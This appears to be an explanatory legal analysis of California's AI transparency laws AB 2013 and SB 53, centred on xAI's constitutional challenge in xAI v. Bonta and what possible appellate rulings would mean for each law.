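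None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

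In early December, Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to set "speed limits" for AI, in the words of CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The laboratories would have to produce independently verified safety reports every month. OES, which mainly receives and reviews information under SB 53, would adjust the limits every quarter.

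KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced a legislative package on 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. A moratorium would be much stronger than a cap on computing power. The Legislature has not yet voted on either.

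## What the court challenge to AB 2013 means for both laws

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The case, xAI v. Bonta, went to Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California. xAI asked him for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. Bernal heard argument on 23 February 2026 and refused the request on 4 March. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other states, which heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

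A company seeking a preliminary injunction must show, among other things, that it is likely to win its case. Bernal decided only that xAI had not shown this, so California could win the appeal and still lose the case.

xAI's lawyers made three constitutional claims in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). They argued that AB 2013 takes the company's trade secrets without paying for them, is too vague to follow, and forces the company to speak.

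### The trade secret claim

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. xAI says its trade secrets include the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. For example, it says any developer might get legal data from the courts' own websites, but one that also found less obvious collections could train a better model.

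xAI's more ambitious argument is that AB 2013 is a "per se" taking, an outright appropriation that the state must pay for whatever its reasons. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others out, and publication ends that. As a fallback, xAI argues that the law is a "regulatory" taking. For that claim, courts weigh the economic damage, the character of the government's action, and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested. xAI began developing models in early 2023, before Irwin introduced her bill, and the law covers systems released as early as 2022.

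In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Hattingh (2026) doubts both arguments. Hattingh knows of no successful per se claim over trade secrets. A company that had invented a better rule for filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. xAI could also hardly have relied on a tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data, because the industry was too new to have one. Hattingh sees some merit in the complaint about older models. California can present disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, but a company cannot decline that condition for a model it has already released.

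Bernal rejected the claim for lack of evidence. He accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its own data or methods to be unusually sensitive, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. He criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He also noted that xAI could sue for compensation if a taking occurred later, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

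xAI had weakened its own case by posting a disclosure that, it told the court, "does not reveal its trade secrets". It could argue only that California might demand more. Oddly, the document its lawyers cited as this disclosure was the company's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, the kind of document that SB 53 requires.

### The vagueness claim

Due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what they must do. xAI complained that it could not tell whether a high-level summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages". It also objected to the undefined terms "dataset" and "data point" and to the open-ended list of topics.

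The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, published extracts from Bernal's order in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" is not perfectly clear by itself, but noted that a precise list follows it. xAI had also used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. He thought an open-ended list was probably acceptable because Ninth Circuit precedent allows laws that list no factors at all.

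Bernal left open whether developers must describe all the data used in a system's "development" or only the data used to "train" it. He wanted more evidence about what the Legislature intended and how the industry uses those words. He also declined to decide whether a company must describe the data behind a system it licenses from someone else, because xAI had not shown that it has one. A start-up that builds on another company's model faces that problem, so it might have a better vagueness claim than xAI.

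### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. Courts still allow many laws that compel speech, and how closely they examine a law depends on the kind of speech it compels. The table sets out the three tests they use, as described in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). Two are named after Supreme Court cases, Central Hudson (1980) and Zauderer (1985).

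| Test | Speech it applies to | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech whose content the law dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| Central Hudson (intermediate scrutiny) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Either side can win |
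| Zauderer | Compelled commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

Judges disagree about what counts as commercial speech. Its core is speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, but courts have also included product information such as warnings and country-of-origin labels.

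They also disagree about what is uncontroversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required notices in crisis pregnancy centres, and refused to apply Zauderer because the notices concerned abortion. Companies have since cited that decision to challenge required disclosures with no obvious political content. Courts have rejected mandatory cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagree about the risk.

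xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It argued that AB 2013 dictates what companies must say and also favours some viewpoints, because it exempts security, aviation and military systems and aims to expose biased data. Sokhansanj had already called the argument about exemptions weak in January. Bernal rejected the argument about bias. The language that xAI quoted came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and nothing in the statute requires a company to report on bias. He thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it helps people compare products. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether its developer used medical data.

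Bernal then chose between the two easier tests and applied Central Hudson rather than Zauderer. He was inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, which would have supported using Zauderer, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising.

That choice gave xAI a possible argument. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of information about training data. But he thought later evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help with important decisions, or that the law requires more than it needs to. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its speech claim, though not a likelihood.

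Accepting summaries as general as OpenAI's would therefore weaken xAI's trade secret claim, but it could also weaken California's defence under Central Hudson, which requires the law to directly advance the state's interest in informing consumers. Such summaries give consumers very little to compare, and xAI could use its competitors' vague documents as evidence that AB 2013 does not work.

### The arguments on appeal

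In its May brief, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied in July that the law requires disclosure of facts that help people choose between models. "That is classic commercial speech," it argued (MLex, 2026, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*).

A week later, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting California, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. Two of xAI's main arguments against treating the summaries as commercial speech are that they do not propose a transaction and that xAI has no economic motive to publish them. The group replied that drug makers have no economic motive to disclose dangerous interactions either, yet courts routinely treat those disclosures as commercial speech. It also compared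 AB 2013 to an ingredient label. xAI's lawyers had likened training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing that the data was a trade secret.

The brief also makes a good case that Bernal chose too strict a test. In a 2019 dispute over warnings about radiation from mobile phones, the Ninth Circuit expressly held that Zauderer covers more than laws against deception. A panel of the court would normally follow that decision. The Knight Institute also asked for a relaxed standard (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026), which is notable because a free speech organisation might be expected to worry about compelled speech.

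Another precedent favours California on commercial speech but not on the choice of test. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices, treating the reports as commercial speech and applying intermediate scrutiny, according to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had filed a brief against the law. xAI says the case is different because drug companies report to the government, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied that Oregon publishes the reports, apart from trade secrets. That reply helps California on speech, but the exception also highlights that AB 2013 lacks the same protection for trade secrets.

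### Why SB 53 is safer on trade secrets

SB 53's rules on redaction and confidentiality make a claim like xAI's harder to bring. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve", though they may also make the required disclosures less informative.

xAI's attack on AB 2013 supports this view. The company objected that developers have no way to mark information as confidential, and that the law does not make them "alert the public to risks or dangers". SB 53 does provide for confidentiality, and risk is its main subject. Hattingh likewise expects SB 53 to be more secure, because it protects trade secrets and because the public has a more urgent interest in preventing mass deaths than in learning about datasets.

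The state could still challenge a redaction, but the dispute would be about whether one passage is a trade secret, and the developer could win it without overturning SB 53.

### Why SB 53 is more exposed on speech

SB 53 compares less favourably with AB 2013 on compelled speech. AB 2013 mostly requires facts about a product, such as when the developer collected its data. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk and what their assessments found. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to connect disclosures to products where possible. Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 support this advice.

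One case concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. The judges reasoned that a company's existing moderation policies might be commercial speech, but the state was making companies express views on politically contested subjects in categories the state had chosen.

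The other decision concerned a California law that more closely resembles SB 53. The law required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and on how they would reduce those risks. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny, because the law required businesses to "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. SB 53's requirements for large developers could be described in much the same way, with "catastrophic risk" in place of the risk to children.

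California could distinguish SB 53 from the child safety law, which made companies judge which content was harmful. Such judgments can lead to censorship of what other people say. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, and does not ask a developer to take a position on hate speech or any similar subject. California could also point out that SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds, describe its own methods, and say that it considers a risk remote. In the acrylamide and glyphosate cases, by contrast, the state wanted businesses to give a warning that many of them thought untrue.

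California's best argument probably concerns the frontier AI framework. A framework describes how the company itself manages risk, so it resembles the existing policies that the Ninth Circuit distinguished from opinions in the social media case. Several companies published such frameworks before SB 53 required them. The basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and supported languages, should be even easier to defend.

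The summaries of risk assessments are harder to defend because they record a company's judgment about how dangerous its product is. Scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, and similar disagreement was enough to defeat the cancer warnings. Reports on models that a company uses only internally raise another problem. Bernal treated AB 2013 as regulating commercial speech because it informs people choosing between products, but nobody outside the company can buy or use an internal model. Keeping these reports confidential protects the secrets in them, but the state still requires the company to write them.

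If a court applied strict scrutiny to SB 53, California could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and that the law covers only a few developers. A challenger could answer that the state already has a confidential channel for sensitive information and could use it for risk assessments too, without making companies publish anything.

In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261, a California law on reporting climate-related financial risk, while an appeal continued. It let SB 253, the state's law on reporting emissions data, go ahead. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) describes the order and the hearing that followed in January. The order is temporary and does not settle whether either law is constitutional, but it shows that a court can block a requirement to report risks while allowing a requirement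 to report data.

### Which rulings would reach SB 53

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 as well as the New York and Illinois laws. It describes the trade secret and vagueness claims as less of a threat to other laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that joined the brief for California, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low" but that a win could have severe consequences.

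The table shows how far each of the main possible rulings would reach.

| Ruling | AB 2013 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI wins on trade secrets | State cannot make xAI reveal them without compensation | Little effect, because developers can redact secrets |
| xAI wins on vagueness | Legislature may have to define the detail required | Little effect, because SB 53 has different wording |
| xAI wins under Central Hudson because the summaries do not help consumers | State cannot enforce the law against xAI for now | Limited effect, because SB 53 also serves public safety |
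| xAI wins because commercial speech covers only proposals to buy or sell | Strict scrutiny, which the law would probably fail | Strict scrutiny for most required disclosures |
| California wins under Zauderer | Stays in force, with a strong precedent behind it | Helps protect product facts, but leaves risk assessments open to challenge |
| California wins because xAI offered too little evidence | Stays in force while the case continues | No direct effect |

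A narrow definition of commercial speech would therefore do the most damage to both laws. Sokhansanj points out that it would also threaten familiar rules on financial, environmental and health disclosures, which gives the judges a reason to avoid it. But SB 53 could face strict scrutiny even if California wins this appeal. A court could accept that AB 2013's training data summaries are commercial speech and still treat SB 53's risk assessments as opinions, which is how the Ninth Circuit treated the risk assessments in the child safety case.

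Even a broad ruling would leave parts of SB 53 in force. Its whistleblower protections restrict how a company treats its employees and do not require it to publish anything. Its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is also easier to defend than a requirement to make statements.

The Supreme Court may change the rules for both laws. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, has asked it to review the Oregon decision, in a case now called PhRMA v. O'Day. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's views, which it does for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). The request suggests that the justices are considering the case, but they may still decline to hear it.

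The petition asks whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for product-specific reporting requirements that aim to correct "information asymmetries", according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026). It also asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. The first question, about speech, matters more for AI developers, because few people would have called AI a highly regulated industry when xAI started in 2023. If the Court required stricter review of such reporting requirements, California could lose much of the precedent it relies on to defend AB 2013, and SB 53's risk assessments would also be harder to defend.
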